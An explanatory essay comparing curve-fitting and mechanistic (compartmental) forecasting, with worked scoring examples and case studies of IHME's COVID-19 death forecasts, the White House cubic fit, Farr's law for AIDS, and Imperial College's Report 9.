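# Curve fitting versus mechanistic models in epidemic and population forecasting, and what their record says about AI forecasts

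## Two ways to forecast, and how forecasts are scored

Epidemiologists forecast how many people a disease will infect or kill, and demographers forecast how many people will live in a country, state or county. Both rely on two methods. In curve fitting, or extrapolation, the forecaster chooses a mathematical function, adjusts it to pass close to past values of the quantity, and extends it forward. A mechanistic model simulates the process behind the quantity, such as infection and recovery, or births, deaths and migration, into the future. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) use the same two methods, but epidemiology and demography have much longer records to check forecasts against, and they have developed ways to score a forecast once the outcome is known.

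### Curve fits and mechanistic models

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a new disease on Monday, 122 on Tuesday and 149 on Wednesday. The count has grown by about 22% each day. A forecaster who fits a curve to these counts extends the pattern and expects 182 on Thursday. The calculation would be the same if the numbers counted visits to a website.

A mechanistic forecast of the same disease needs facts about how it spreads. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, each infectious person would infect 0.3 others a day if everyone else could still catch the disease, and a tenth of the infectious recover each day. With 10 people infectious and 990 susceptible, the next day brings about 3 new infections and 1 recovery. The forecaster repeats this calculation for each day. As fewer people remain susceptible, each infectious person infects fewer others. When only a third of the town is still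 susceptible, recoveries equal new infections and the outbreak peaks. The peak follows from the arithmetic, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume one. Epidemiologists call this a compartmental model, because it moves people between groups such as susceptible, infectious and removed.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Harvard epidemiologists Holmdahl and Buckee explained in *Wrong but Useful* (2020) that the two methods suit different questions. A curve fit can help a hospital plan for the next few weeks. It doesn't model transmission, so they thought it poorly suited to predicting when an epidemic will peak or whether it will return. They classed the first version of the best-known American COVID-19 forecast, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), as a curve fit. Mechanistic models let a planner change an assumption, such as how long immunity lasts, and see the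 effect over months or years.

Most real forecasts mix the two. An epidemiologist who runs a compartmental model usually sets its infection rate by fitting the model to recent case counts. Demographers mostly use the cohort-component method, which ages each age group forward and applies birth, death and migration rates. The encyclopedia entry *Population Forecasts* explains that this method needs assumptions about how those rates will change. Forecasters often get these assumptions by extending past trends. Some recent epidemic forecasters put neural networks inside compartmental models. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (2026) warns that these hybrids still struggle when the data show only part of the epidemic and when conditions change during it. Even a mechanistic forecast may therefore depend on extrapolated inputs, and it helps to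 check which ones.

### Forecasts, projections and baselines

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, while a projection, or scenario, is a statement of what would happen if stated assumptions held. "The county will have 1,000 admissions next month" is a forecast, and adding "if schools stay open" makes it a projection. If the schools close and 400 patients are admitted, the forecast was wrong, but the projection remains untested. Demographers rely on this distinction. *Population projections*, an entry by the French research institute IPP, describes a projection as a calculation of what follows "if such trends continue" and says it is not a forecast in the strict sense.

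The line between forecasts and scenario projections is less firm in practice. In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) point out that forecasts rest on assumptions too, but a forecaster includes the uncertainty about those assumptions in the answer. They add that a set of scenarios becomes a proper forecast if it covers the main uncertainties and somebody assigns a probability to each scenario. If an agency publishes several scenarios and labels one the most likely, most readers will think it has issued a forecast. Projections are also harder to score, and *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* leaves them out because they can't be compared with observed data as fairly as forecasts can.

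Interpreting a score also requires knowing the forecast's lead time and having a baseline to compare it with. The lead time is how far ahead the forecast looks, so a forecast made on 1 March for 29 March has a lead time of four weeks. The baseline is a deliberately simple forecast that a serious method should beat, such as "no change". Suppose a hospital admitted 100 patients this week and a forecaster expects 120 next week. If 150 arrive, the forecaster does better than the baseline, missing by 30 instead of 50. If only 105 arrive, the baseline does better, missing by 5 while the forecaster misses by 15.

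### Scores

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average size of the errors, each taken as a percentage of the true value. Suppose a forecaster issues three forecasts: 120 when the truth is 150, 110 when the truth is 100, and 130 when the truth is 100. The errors are 20%, 10% and 30%, so the MAPE is 20%. Because MAPE has no units, readers can use it to compare errors for a small county with errors for a large state. But a forecast that is half the true value scores 50% while one that is double scores 100%, so MAPE favors forecasts that run low. The percentage is also undefined when the true value is zero. Hyndman's *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* criticizes the common measures for producing such "infinite or undefined values".

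MAPE scores only single-number forecasts, and most epidemic forecasts now come with a range. A prediction interval is a range for the outcome together with a probability. An 80% interval of 90 to 150 admissions means the forecaster sees an 80% chance that admissions will fall in that range. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals for 50 states, about 40 outcomes should fall inside them. If only 30 do, coverage is 60% and the intervals were too narrow. But a forecaster can also reach 80% coverage by giving absurdly wide intervals for most states and absurdly narrow ones for the rest, so coverage alone is not enough to judge forecasts.

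The weighted interval score (WIS) deals with this by counting width and misses together. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many American teams. Lower is better. The calculation begins with a score for each interval:

- Take the width of the interval.
- If the outcome falls outside, add the distance by which it missed, multiplied by 2/α, where α is the probability that the interval leaves out (0.2 for an 80% interval, so the multiplier is 10).

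The WIS then adds the interval scores, each multiplied by α/2, to half the distance between the forecast's median and the observed value. It divides this total by the number of intervals plus one half. For example, two forecasts might each have a median of 120 admissions and one 80% interval, which runs from 90 to 150 in the narrow forecast and from 60 to 180 in the wide one.

| Forecast | WIS if 140 arrive | WIS if 160 arrive |
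|---|---|---|
| Narrow (90 to 150) | 10.7 | 24.0 |
| Wide (60 to 180) | 14.7 | 21.3 |

With 160 admissions, for example, the narrow interval scores 60 for its width plus 10 × 10 for the miss, for a total of 160. The WIS is (0.5 × 40 + 0.1 × 160) / 1.5 = 24. The narrow forecast scores better when the outcome falls inside its interval and worse when it falls outside. If a forecast has no interval, its WIS is the size of the miss. The Forecast Hub asked its teams for eleven intervals, from 10% to 98%, but the score is calculated the same way.

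Different scores can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compared a forecast centred on 60 with a tighter one centred on 80, for a case where the outcome was 190. The forecast of 80 had the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because it was closer. The forecast of 60 had the better logarithmic score, an older measure that uses only the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome, because its wider spread gave slightly more probability to an extreme value. Bracher and colleagues argue that closeness matters more to somebody ordering hospital beds. Epidemic forecasters have largely adopted the WIS, and *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting from wastewater, describes it as the field's de facto standard. The WIS is in the units of the data, so it grows with the size of the place, and it usually grows with the lead time too. Evaluators therefore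 often report it relative to a baseline.

### Why a good fit does not settle the future

None of these scores can be calculated until the outcome is known. Before that, a reader can judge a forecast only by how well its model fits past data, which is weak evidence that the forecast is accurate.

An outbreak has 100 cases, growing at a rate of 0.2 a day, as in the hospital example. One forecaster fits an exponential curve, which grows at that rate forever. Two others fit logistic curves, which begin like an exponential, then slow down and level off at a ceiling, set at 1,000,000 cases in one curve and 100,000 in the other.

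| Day | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 739 | 738 | 734 |
| 20 | 5,460 | 5,431 | 5,182 |
| 40 | about 298,000 | about 230,000 | about 75,000 |

At day 10 the curves differ by five cases. At day 20 the highest and lowest differ by about 5%, a gap that a few days of late reporting could easily hide. By day 40 the exponential is four times as high as the lower logistic curve. All three curves fit the data up to day 20 about equally well, so the forecast depends almost entirely on which function the forecaster chose.

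It might seem that the forecaster could estimate the ceiling from the data. Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2022), in *Accuracy of predicting epidemic outbreaks*, show why this fails early on. Only one logistic curve passes through any three equally spaced counts *y1*, *y2* and *y3*, and its ceiling is

*y1* + (*y2* − *y1*)² / (*y2* × *G*), where *G* = *y2*/*y3* − *y1*/*y2*.

*G* measures how far growth has slowed below a pure exponential. Early in an epidemic it is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies every error. In the example with the ceiling of 100,000, the counts at days 0, 10 and 20 make *G* about 0.0055. If the count at day 20 is 3% too high, the formula gives a ceiling of about 404,000, and if it is 3% too low, about 56,000. If it is 5% too high, no logistic curve fits. In one example from Prasse and colleagues, a third of the way to the turning point, a small error in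 the latest count shifts the estimated ceiling by more than 10,000 times the size of the error. They also fitted logistic curves to the first third of the first COVID-19 wave in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and South Africa. The curves matched the past well and gave usable forecasts for about four days.

Some functions give nonsensical values outside the data they were fitted to. In May 2020 the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a cubic curve fitted to US daily Covid deaths. According to press accounts, it showed deaths falling to almost nothing by the middle of the month. The statistician Thomas Lumley, in StatsChat's *Prediction is hard* (2020), pointed out that the same formula, run backwards, gives millions of deaths a day in the previous December. The curve was a reasonable way to smooth the data for a chart, but not to forecast. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*,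 a guide for people who test forecasts, includes among its 32 principles a rule against picking a time-series model by how well it fits past data.

### Castro and colleagues on the turning point

One might expect a mechanistic model to do better, because it includes what makes an epidemic peak and decline. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied this formally in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, using a compartmental model with one extra group for people in lockdown. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate *q* and leave it at a rate *p*. Without confinement, each infectious person infects *R0* others on average. Under a lasting lockdown, that number falls towards *R0* × *p*/(*p* + *q*). The epidemic shrinks if the number is below 1 and keeps growing exponentially, but more slowly, if it is above 1.

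But the curve of cases bends in both situations. Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the national lockdown. The model fitted the past data well, but its 95% interval for the future ranged from a flattening epidemic to continued exponential growth. Only 26% of the parameter values consistent with the data led to a peak under the lockdown.

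Spain's peak came around 18 April. The model's data ended on 29 March, and Spain closed all non-essential businesses the next day. The model described the country under the earlier rules, so its output was a projection in the sense above, and the timing of the peak does not make the 26% wrong. Even after the peak, with data up to 9 May, the range of estimated dates for Spain to drop below 1,000 cases was still about three months wide.

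To rule out bad data as the explanation, Castro and colleagues then generated an epidemic from their own model, with no noise or gaps, and fitted the model to the growing phase. With the parameters they chose, growth would slow from about 0.40 a day to about 0.02 a day but never stop. The fit correctly gave only a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control, but its future size remained very uncertain, and more days of data did not always narrow the range. They conclude that a forecaster can give probabilities, which are reliable only over a short lead time, but cannot give a date for the peak. A logistic curve does worse here because it always levels off, so it cannot represent an epidemic that slows without stopping.

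### The same trouble inside mechanistic models

This difficulty applies generally to mechanistic models whose parameters come from early data. In the simplest compartmental model, early growth depends on the infection rate minus the rate at which people stop being infectious. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an epidemic with rates of 0.21 and 0.07 a day, which differ by 0.14 and give an *R0*, the ratio of the two, of 3. Rates of 0.30 and 0.16 also differ by 0.14 but give an *R0* of about 1.9, and rates of 0.175 and 0.035 differ by the same amount but give an *R0* of 5. The three epidemics look nearly alike at the start. By the model's equations, the share of the population infectious at the peak is 13% when *R0* is 1.9, 30% when it is 3 and 48% when it is 5.

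When Melikechi and colleagues added random noise to the simulated counts and refitted the model 1,000 times, the estimates of *R0* ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even with data up to the peak. They used a lot of noise for illustration, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 cases a day in a population of 10 million, so the range doesn't show how much estimates would vary for a well-measured epidemic. The estimates fell along a line on which the difference between the two rates hardly changes, and this pattern is more general.

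A mechanistic model can use measurements that don't come from the case curve. For example, doctors can measure how long patients stay infectious. If they find a removal rate of 0.07, then a growth rate of 0.14 implies an infection rate of 0.21 and an *R0* of 3. Nobody can measure the ceiling of a logistic curve this way, because population size sets only an upper limit and a single wave may stop far below it. The outside measurement helps less when the modeller leaves many other parameters free, and Castro and colleagues caution that larger models often have enough free parameters to reproduce the same data in many different ways.

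## The IHME curve fit of US COVID-19 deaths

On 26 March 2020 the University of Washington's IHME published forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and hospital demand for every US state. The university's hospitals had asked for help planning for a surge in patients, and IHME extended the work to the whole country. Three days later Deborah Birx cited the forecasts at a White House briefing. Schroeder (2021) recounts in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* that they quickly became some of the most relied-upon in the United States. IHME had made them by fitting a curve to deaths, and the only influence on the epidemic it took into account was social distancing.

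### Fitting the curve

IHME worked from deaths because tests were scarce, so the number of confirmed cases depended heavily on who could get tested. For each place, the researchers divided cumulative deaths by population and adjusted the rate for the age of the residents. They started the clock on the day the rate passed 0.31 deaths per million. Twenty-seven states had passed that mark by late March, along with 44 other regions. *CurveFit Tool and Analyses* (2020), IHME's technical appendix, gives the function they then fitted:

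*D*(*t*) = (*p*/2) × (1 + erf(*a* × (*t* − *b*)))

*D*(*t*) is the cumulative death rate on day *t*. The Gaussian error function, erf, climbs from −1 to 1 in an S shape, so the whole expression climbs from zero to *p*. The curve has three parameters:

- *p*, the level, is the total at which deaths stop.
- *b*, the peak timing, is the day with the most deaths.
- *a*, the slope, controls how sharply deaths rise.

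IHME tried a logistic curve first and dropped it because the error function fitted the available data better.

Most states had only a week or two of deaths to fit, and early data do not determine the peak, so IHME fitted all the places together. Each place had its own three parameters, but the fit pulled them towards the average across places, most strongly for places with the least data. New York's curve depended largely on its own deaths, while a state that had barely passed the threshold got a curve close to the average.

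IHME used social distancing to estimate when deaths would peak. It counted the days between the threshold and the arrival of four kinds of restriction: school closures, business closures, stay-at-home orders and travel limits. A day with one measure in force counted as 0.67 of a day, a day with two as 0.334, and a day with three or four as zero. IHME then added a fixed lag taken from Wuhan, scaled the result so that Wuhan scored 1, and made the peak day proportional to the score. A state that scored 1.2 would take 20% longer than Wuhan to peak, before any adjustment for its own data. In some versions the score set the level of the curve instead of the peak day, and IHME combined the results.

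Wuhan had the only epidemic that had run its course, so its data largely determined the model's estimate of how much distancing would do elsewhere. IHME assumed that states that had not yet imposed all the measures would do so within a week and then keep them.

### Why deaths had to fall as fast as they rose

Daily deaths are the slope of the cumulative curve, which works out as:

*D*′(*t*) = (*p* × *a* / √π) × exp(−*a*² × (*t* − *b*)²)

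This is a bell curve, symmetric about its peak because the day enters the formula only through its squared distance from the peak. With a level of 10,000 deaths and a slope of 0.05, the curve gives 282 deaths a day at the peak and 104 a day 20 days before and after it. Half the deaths come before the peak, so the final total under this curve is twice the deaths up to the peak.

The bell curve also forces deaths to fall by a growing percentage each day after the peak. Its daily growth rate drops by the same amount each day, half a percentage point in this example. Deaths grow by about 10% a day 20 days before the peak and shrink by about 10% a day 20 days after it. Forty days after the peak they are shrinking by 20% a day, and only about 5 people a day are dying. In a compartmental model, if distancing holds steady and most people are still susceptible, deaths settle into a decline of a constant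 percentage each day. If each infected person infects just under one other, that percentage is small and the tail lasts for months, which no choice of *p*, *a* and *b* can reproduce with a bell curve.

IHME had reasons for choosing this shape. Findl and Suárez (2021), in *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, note that Wuhan's epidemic had been roughly symmetric. They quote IHME's director, Christopher Murray, who objected that the transmission models of the time showed infections growing exponentially until everybody had caught the disease. In Wuhan, people had stopped meeting and deaths had peaked early, so a curve fitted to Wuhan reflected that response without anybody modelling it. Aravkin, an IHME researcher, adds that the rigid shape kept long-range forecasts stable.

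### What IHME forecast and what happened

The first forecast was 81,114 US deaths over the next four months, with a 95% range from 38,242 to 162,106. It also predicted that daily deaths would fall below 10 by the first week of June. The actual count reached 150,062 on 29 July, a few days after the four months ended, according to CIDRAP's *US tops 150,000 COVID deaths amid broad disease spread*. About 1,000 people were still dying each day. The central forecast was 46% too low, but the actual count was within the range.

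On 5 April, IHME left its forecast of total deaths almost unchanged and narrowed the range. KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed* reported that IHME then cut the total to about 60,000 and raised it to 68,000 a week later. On 29 April, the day the actual toll passed 60,000, IHME forecast 72,433 deaths by 4 August. The Cato Institute pointed out that this implied only about 12,000 more deaths in over three months, when about 2,000 people a day had been dying in April. IHME (2020) counted 158,000 deaths by 6 August, which puts the toll on 4 August at roughly 156,000.

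| Forecast issued | Deaths by about the start of August | 95% range | Outcome inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 | Yes |
| 5 April | 81,766 | 49,431 to 136,401 | No |
| Mid-April | 68,000 | 30,188 to 175,965 | Yes |
| 29 April | 72,433 | about 60,000 to 115,000 | No |
| 4 May, after a change of model | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 | Yes |

The curve fit's forecast of 29 April used five more weeks of data than the first one, but it was further from the outcome and its range was less than half as wide.

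State forecasts could miss by more. On 27 March IHME expected 10,243 deaths in New York, with an upper limit of 26,444. Three days later it expected 15,546, with an upper limit of 22,255. By 22 June, 31,125 New Yorkers had died. A single bell curve also cannot represent a second wave. Lohr's *Revisiting COVID-19 Model Predictions from April* plots Arizona's deaths against IHME's curve of 13 April and shows that they had left the 95% band by the end of July.

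The model predicted the timing of the peak much better. Murray wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *My research team makes COVID-19 death projections* (2020) that IHME had predicted a national peak in deaths on 15 April and that the peak came on 16 April. IHME made this prediction about three weeks ahead, and the peak date was what hospitals most needed to know. But the peak was a single event, and the forecast for the following weeks failed. Murray acknowledged in the same article that the model had not predicted the "long, slow decline".

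### Marchant and colleagues' test

A four-month total gives only one outcome to check. Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, got many more by checking IHME's next-day forecasts for every state. They judged the model only by its forecasts, counting how often a state's reported deaths fell outside IHME's 95% interval. If the intervals were right, about 5% of states, or two or three, should have fallen outside them each day. The actual share was 73% on 30 March, then 67%, 76% and 51% over the next three days.

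Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024), in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, point out that IHME calculated its intervals as if each day's error were independent of the last. But IHME was fitting cumulative deaths, and today's total includes yesterday's, so if yesterday's total is above the curve, today's probably is too. Twenty daily totals therefore carry much less information than twenty independent measurements, and ignoring this is one reason IHME's intervals were too narrow.

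Another possible explanation comes from IHME's appendix, which describes the simulated curves behind the intervals as versions of the average path. Reported deaths on any one day scatter around that path because of chance and late paperwork. Part of the failure may therefore come from comparing noisy daily counts with a range meant for a smooth curve, a distinction a hospital planner could not have seen from the chart.

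On 5 April IHME changed how it set the width of the intervals. It refitted the model to shortened records, measured the forecast errors at each lead time, and based the width on those errors. Marchant and colleagues found that coverage improved during April as the intervals widened, but that the central forecasts became no more accurate.

State death totals were easier to predict over a week. *Effect of mitigation measures on the spreading of COVID-19 in hard-hit states* compares IHME's forecast of 21 April with the actual totals on 27 April. IHME's average error was 10.7%, against 8.9% for a rival model fitted only to local data. This accuracy is a modest achievement, since most of the people in those totals had already died when IHME made the forecast.

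### Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell's critique

While the IHME model was still guiding the White House, three epidemiologists and statisticians criticized it in *Caution Warranted* (Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell, 2020) as "a statistical model with no epidemiologic basis". They agreed with IHME that hospitals might run short of beds and that lockdowns should stay, but thought it overstated the certainty of its forecasts.

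Their main argument was about the borrowed curves. IHME assumed that every region would adopt distancing, that it would work equally well everywhere, and that it would keep working. Few regions had been through a complete epidemic, and those that had were unusual. China had imposed severe restrictions after only 17 recorded deaths, and South Korea had tested widely enough to isolate cases early. Forecasts based on declines in the places that controlled the virus soonest will tend to underestimate deaths elsewhere.

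They also doubted the data. Italy reported only hospital deaths, and in Bergamo unexpected deaths were several times the official COVID-19 count. Undercounting by a steady proportion changes the curve's level but not its shape. Reporting delays are worse because they hide the newest deaths and make early growth look slower than it is.

Jewell and colleagues thought the published ranges, though wide, were too narrow because they left out errors in the data, in the choice of curve and in the assumptions about distancing. They warned that readers were treating the upper limit as a worst case. IHME's numbers implied that fewer than 5% of people would catch the virus, so a wider spread would kill more people than the upper limit. They concluded that the model might be reliable only for the short term. Marchant and colleagues' results cast doubt on even its short-term reliability, at least for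 daily deaths in late March.

IHME's replies mainly defended the revisions. Theo Vos, a professor at the institute, told reporters that the changes were "well within the uncertainty bounds we predicted", and Murray argued that a model should change as often as the data do. Ruth Etzioni, an epidemiologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, saw the constant changes as evidence that the model was unreliable. Vos was right about New York's first revision, since the new figure of 15,546 was well inside the original range. But New York's toll ended above the upper limits of both forecasts, so it matters little that the revision stayed within the first range.

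### Forecast or projection

Schroeder, a philosopher, argues that IHME's early April model was a conditional projection and that critics were wrong to judge it by the death toll. IHME did not make this defence itself, but its web page carried the heading "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020". Full distancing meant strict stay-at-home orders and closed schools and businesses in every state. Much of the country never had these measures, and IHME did not argue that it would. The model projected about 60,000 deaths, and 107,000 people had died by the end of May. On Schroeder's reading, if the model was right, strict distancing would have prevented the other 47,000 deaths.

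He supports the figure with Germany, which had about 9,000 deaths in its first wave and about a quarter of the US population. Scaled to the US population, that would be about 36,000 deaths, so 60,000 was not absurd for a country that locked down firmly.

IHME's website, however, described the output as a forecast meant to help hospitals prepare, and a hospital ordering ventilators needs to know how many patients will come. When critics attacked the numbers, Murray said, "We were willing to make a forecast." He also expressed surprise that most states had not adopted the measures, which suggests he had thought they probably would, and that the output was a forecast in the ordinary sense.

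Schroeder is right that the total alone cannot refute a projection whose condition never held, but two other parts of the record still count against the model. Later policy can explain almost none of the next-day misses in late March, because most people who died on 31 March had caught the virus weeks earlier. The bell shape also failed in places that did lock down. Spain met the condition reasonably well, with one of Europe's strictest lockdowns, yet Findl and Suárez show that it had a flat peak and a much slower decline than IHME had projected.

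A governor deciding whether to lift restrictions needs at least two projections, one with the restrictions and one without, but IHME offered only the first. Schroeder notes that the White House nevertheless cited the model to support extending distancing for a much shorter time than the model assumed.

### Repairing the curve

IHME first revised its model on 17 April. It replaced the single bell curve with a weighted sum of 13 copies, with peaks two days apart, centred on the peak from the original fit. Each copy had a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to match the deaths so far. The sum could have a flat top or fall at a different rate than it rose. IHME also began using mobile phone data to estimate how much each type of restriction had reduced movement, and assumed that states would adopt the remaining measures within three weeks instead of one.

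Findl and Suárez report that the new version followed deaths in late April and early May much better. Its long-range forecasts remained poor because the last of its 13 peaks comes only 12 days after the central one. After that day, every copy of the curve falls by a larger percentage each day. The new version could therefore delay the collapse in forecast deaths by up to 12 days, but could not turn it into a slow decline. On 29 April, IHME still expected only 72,433 deaths, which is consistent with this limit.

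On 4 May IHME combined the curve fit with a compartmental model, which had an extra group for people who were infected but not yet infectious. Mokdad (2020), in *COVID-19 Projections*, outlines the procedure:

1. Fit the curve to past deaths and use it for the next eight days.
2. Find the infection rate on each of those days that makes the compartmental model reproduce the deaths.
3. Estimate how that rate has varied with mobility, testing, temperature and population density.
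4. Forecast those four factors, and from them the future infection rate.
5. Run the compartmental model forward and convert infections into deaths.

With the hybrid model, IHME (2020) expected 134,475 deaths by 4 August, nearly double its forecast from five days before. Even the bottom of the new range, 95,092, was well above the previous central forecast (GeekWire, *COVID-19 death projection*). Roughly 156,000 people had died by that date, so the hybrid's forecast three months ahead was about 14% too low, compared with about 54% for the last curve fit.

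The new structure does not account for all of the increase. IHME changed its assumptions about distancing at the same time, allowing for rising mobility and for the 31 states it expected to ease restrictions by 11 May. Nobody can tell from the totals how much of the increase came from each change. The changes are connected, though, because the old curve had no infection rate that IHME could raise when people started moving around again. The hybrid did less well at forecasting one day ahead than three months ahead. Marchant and colleagues found that its intervals covered fewer of the daily counts than the widened April intervals had.

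In June IHME replaced the fitted bell curves with flexible splines, which join short pieces of curve, and added mask use and the seasonal pattern of pneumonia deaths to the factors behind the infection rate. Based on the pneumonia data, IHME expected less transmission until mid-August. By early July, Murray conceded that recent events seemed to have cancelled that benefit. The epidemic model was now mechanistic, but its summer forecast depended on the new virus following the past seasonal pattern of pneumonia deaths.

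### The cubic fit and Farr's law

The White House "cubic fit" of May 2020, which showed daily deaths near zero by the middle of the month, had far less justification than IHME's curve. None of a cubic's four coefficients corresponds to anything in an epidemic. Unlike a cubic, IHME's bell curve goes to zero on both sides, and its peak depended on when governments acted. The cubic fit soon proved wrong, as the toll rose from about 68,000 on 4 May to 107,000 at the end of the month, an average of about 1,400 deaths a day.

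Jewell and colleagues warned that IHME's method might repeat the fallacy of Farr's law, which treats an epidemic as a normal curve whose fall mirrors its rise. The law is named after William Farr, a 19th-century English statistician. In its best-known modern failure, Bregman and Langmuir's *Farr's law applied to AIDS projections* (1990) fitted a normal curve to US AIDS cases from 1982 to 1987. The curve fit closely and projected a peak in late 1988 and a total of about 200,000 cases. The country had reported more than 200,000 by the end of 1991 and more than 770,000 by the end of 2000. The government broadened its definition of AIDS in 1993, which raised the later count, but cases had already passed the forecast total by then. Without treatment, AIDS typically appears about a decade after infection, so many people who fell ill in the 1990s were already infected when Bregman and Langmuir made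 their forecast but did not yet appear in the case data.

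## Compartmental models of COVID-19

Unlike Bregman and Langmuir's AIDS curve, a compartmental model includes people who are infected but are not yet in the case data. Governments relied on such models from the first weeks of COVID-19 for forecasts and for projections under different policies.

### The equations and the final size of an epidemic

The simplest compartmental model divides a population of *N* people into *S* who are susceptible, *I* who are infectious and *R* who are removed, meaning that they have recovered with immunity or died. Three equations give the rate at which each group changes:

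- *dS/dt* = −*β* × *S* × *I* / *N*
- *dI/dt* = *β* × *S* × *I* / *N* − *γ* × *I*
- *dR/dt* = *γ* × *I*

Here *β* is the number of people an infectious person would infect each day if everybody else were susceptible, and *γ* is the rate at which infectious people recover or die. An infectious person stays infectious for 1/*γ* days on average, so at the start of an epidemic each one infects an average of *β*/*γ* others, which is the basic reproduction number, *R0*. The number of infectious people grows until the susceptible share of the population falls to 1/*R0*, and then it declines.

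The equations also give the total number of people who will ever catch the disease. Dividing the first equation by the third removes both time and *I*, leaving *dS/dR* = −*R0* × *S*/*N*. The solution, if almost everybody is susceptible at the start, is *S* = *N* × exp(−*R0* × *R*/*N*). When the epidemic ends, nobody is infectious. If *z* is the share of people who caught the disease, then *R* is *zN* and *S* is (1 − *z*)*N*, so

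*z* = 1 − exp(−*R0* × *z*).

One can solve this by guessing a value of *z*, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the answer. With *R0* = 2.4 and a first guess of 0.5, the results are 0.70, 0.81, 0.86 and 0.87, settling at about 0.88. The epidemic peaks when 58% of people have caught the disease, but so many are infectious by then that another 30% catch it before the epidemic ends.

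### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published the pandemic's best-known projections. Their paper, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020), usually called Report 9, modelled Great Britain and the United States by adapting a simulation they had built for pandemic influenza. The simulation follows individuals instead of whole groups, and uses census data to place each person in a household and, where appropriate, a school or workplace. Each person still moves from susceptible to infectious to removed, as in the equations above, but can catch the virus only from somebody they meet. In the simulation, about a third of infections happen at home, a third at school or work, and a third elsewhere.

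The main assumptions were:

- *R0* is 2.4, based on early growth in Wuhan, with values from 2.0 to 2.6 as alternatives.
- An average of 6.5 days passes between one infection and the infections it causes.
- The virus kills 0.9% of the people it infects, with a 95% range from 0.4% to 1.4%. The risk rises from 0.002% for children under 10 to 9.3% for people over 80.
- About 4.4% of infected people need a hospital bed, and 30% of those need critical care.
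- People who recover stay immune, at least in the short term.

The team then chose the number of early infections so that simulated deaths matched the real count up to 14 March.

The model projected that if governments did nothing and people did not change their behaviour, 81% of people in Great Britain and the United States would catch the virus. About 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. Demand for critical care would peak at more than 30 times the supply.

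The British total is easy to check roughly by hand. Great Britain had about 65 million people. If 88% of them caught the virus, as the final-size equation predicts, and 0.9% of those died, the toll would be about 515,000. With Imperial's figure of 81%, it would be about 470,000. The simulation's share is lower, as expected when people keep meeting the same family and colleagues. The team therefore hardly needed the detailed simulation for the headline number, but it let them compare policies.

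Ferguson and colleagues considered two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping it, so immunity builds up while hospitals face a lower peak. Suppression brings the number of people each case infects below 1, so the epidemic shrinks, but it has to continue until a vaccine arrives. The table gives the results for Great Britain with *R0* at 2.4. In the suppression scenarios, the government turns distancing on when weekly critical-care cases pass a threshold and off when they fall to a quarter of it. The ranges cover thresholds from 60 to 400 cases.

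| Policy | Deaths | Peak critical-care beds needed |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine households, distance the over-70s | about 250,000 | about a third as many |
| Suppression: isolate cases, quarantine households, distance everybody | 85,000 to 98,000 | 9,700 to 11,000 |
| Suppression: isolate cases, distance everybody, close schools and universities | 12,000 to 53,000 | 1,200 to 5,700 |
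| Suppression: all four measures | 8,700 to 39,000 | 1,200 to 4,900 |

Only the policies with school closures came close to keeping demand within the roughly 5,000 critical-care beds that Great Britain could provide in an emergency. With all four measures, distancing would be in force for about three-quarters of the two years simulated. The team concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

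Counterintuitively, adding school and university closures to the three mitigation measures in the table raised the number of deaths in the model. With the closures, mitigation reduced deaths by about 30% instead of about half. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) reran the public version of the code and traced the cause in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*. Closures keep many young people from catching the virus in the first wave, so they are still susceptible when schools reopen and catch it in a second wave. When the over-70s then stop distancing, enough people are infectious to start a third and deadlier wave among the old. A curve fitted to deaths could not have produced this result, which assumes that no vaccine arrives.

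### What could be checked in Report 9

The actual death toll cannot show whether the projection of 510,000 deaths was right, because that projection assumed that nobody reacted to the epidemic. Ferguson and colleagues called this unlikely and wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour even if governments did nothing. Britain locked down a week after they published. Their other scenarios are also hard to score because, as Rice and colleagues point out, none of them specifically represented the lockdown.

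Imperial's assumed fatality rate held up reasonably well, since Rice and colleagues put it at around 1% later in 2020. Its estimate of *R0* was too low for Britain. Rice and colleagues found that the code matched British deaths when *R0* was between 3.0 and 3.5 and the epidemic started earlier. Cases in early March may have been doubling every three days, while Imperial had assumed that the rate at which new infections were seeded doubled every five.

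This error affects the worst-case projection much less than the projections for the policies. In Report 9, raising *R0* from 2.0 to 2.6 increased projected deaths with no measures by about a third, from 410,000 to 550,000. With all four suppression measures and the lowest threshold, projected deaths more than doubled, from 5,600 to 12,000. With no measures, most people catch the virus at either value of *R0*, but suppression brings transmission close to the point where an epidemic turns from shrinking to growing.

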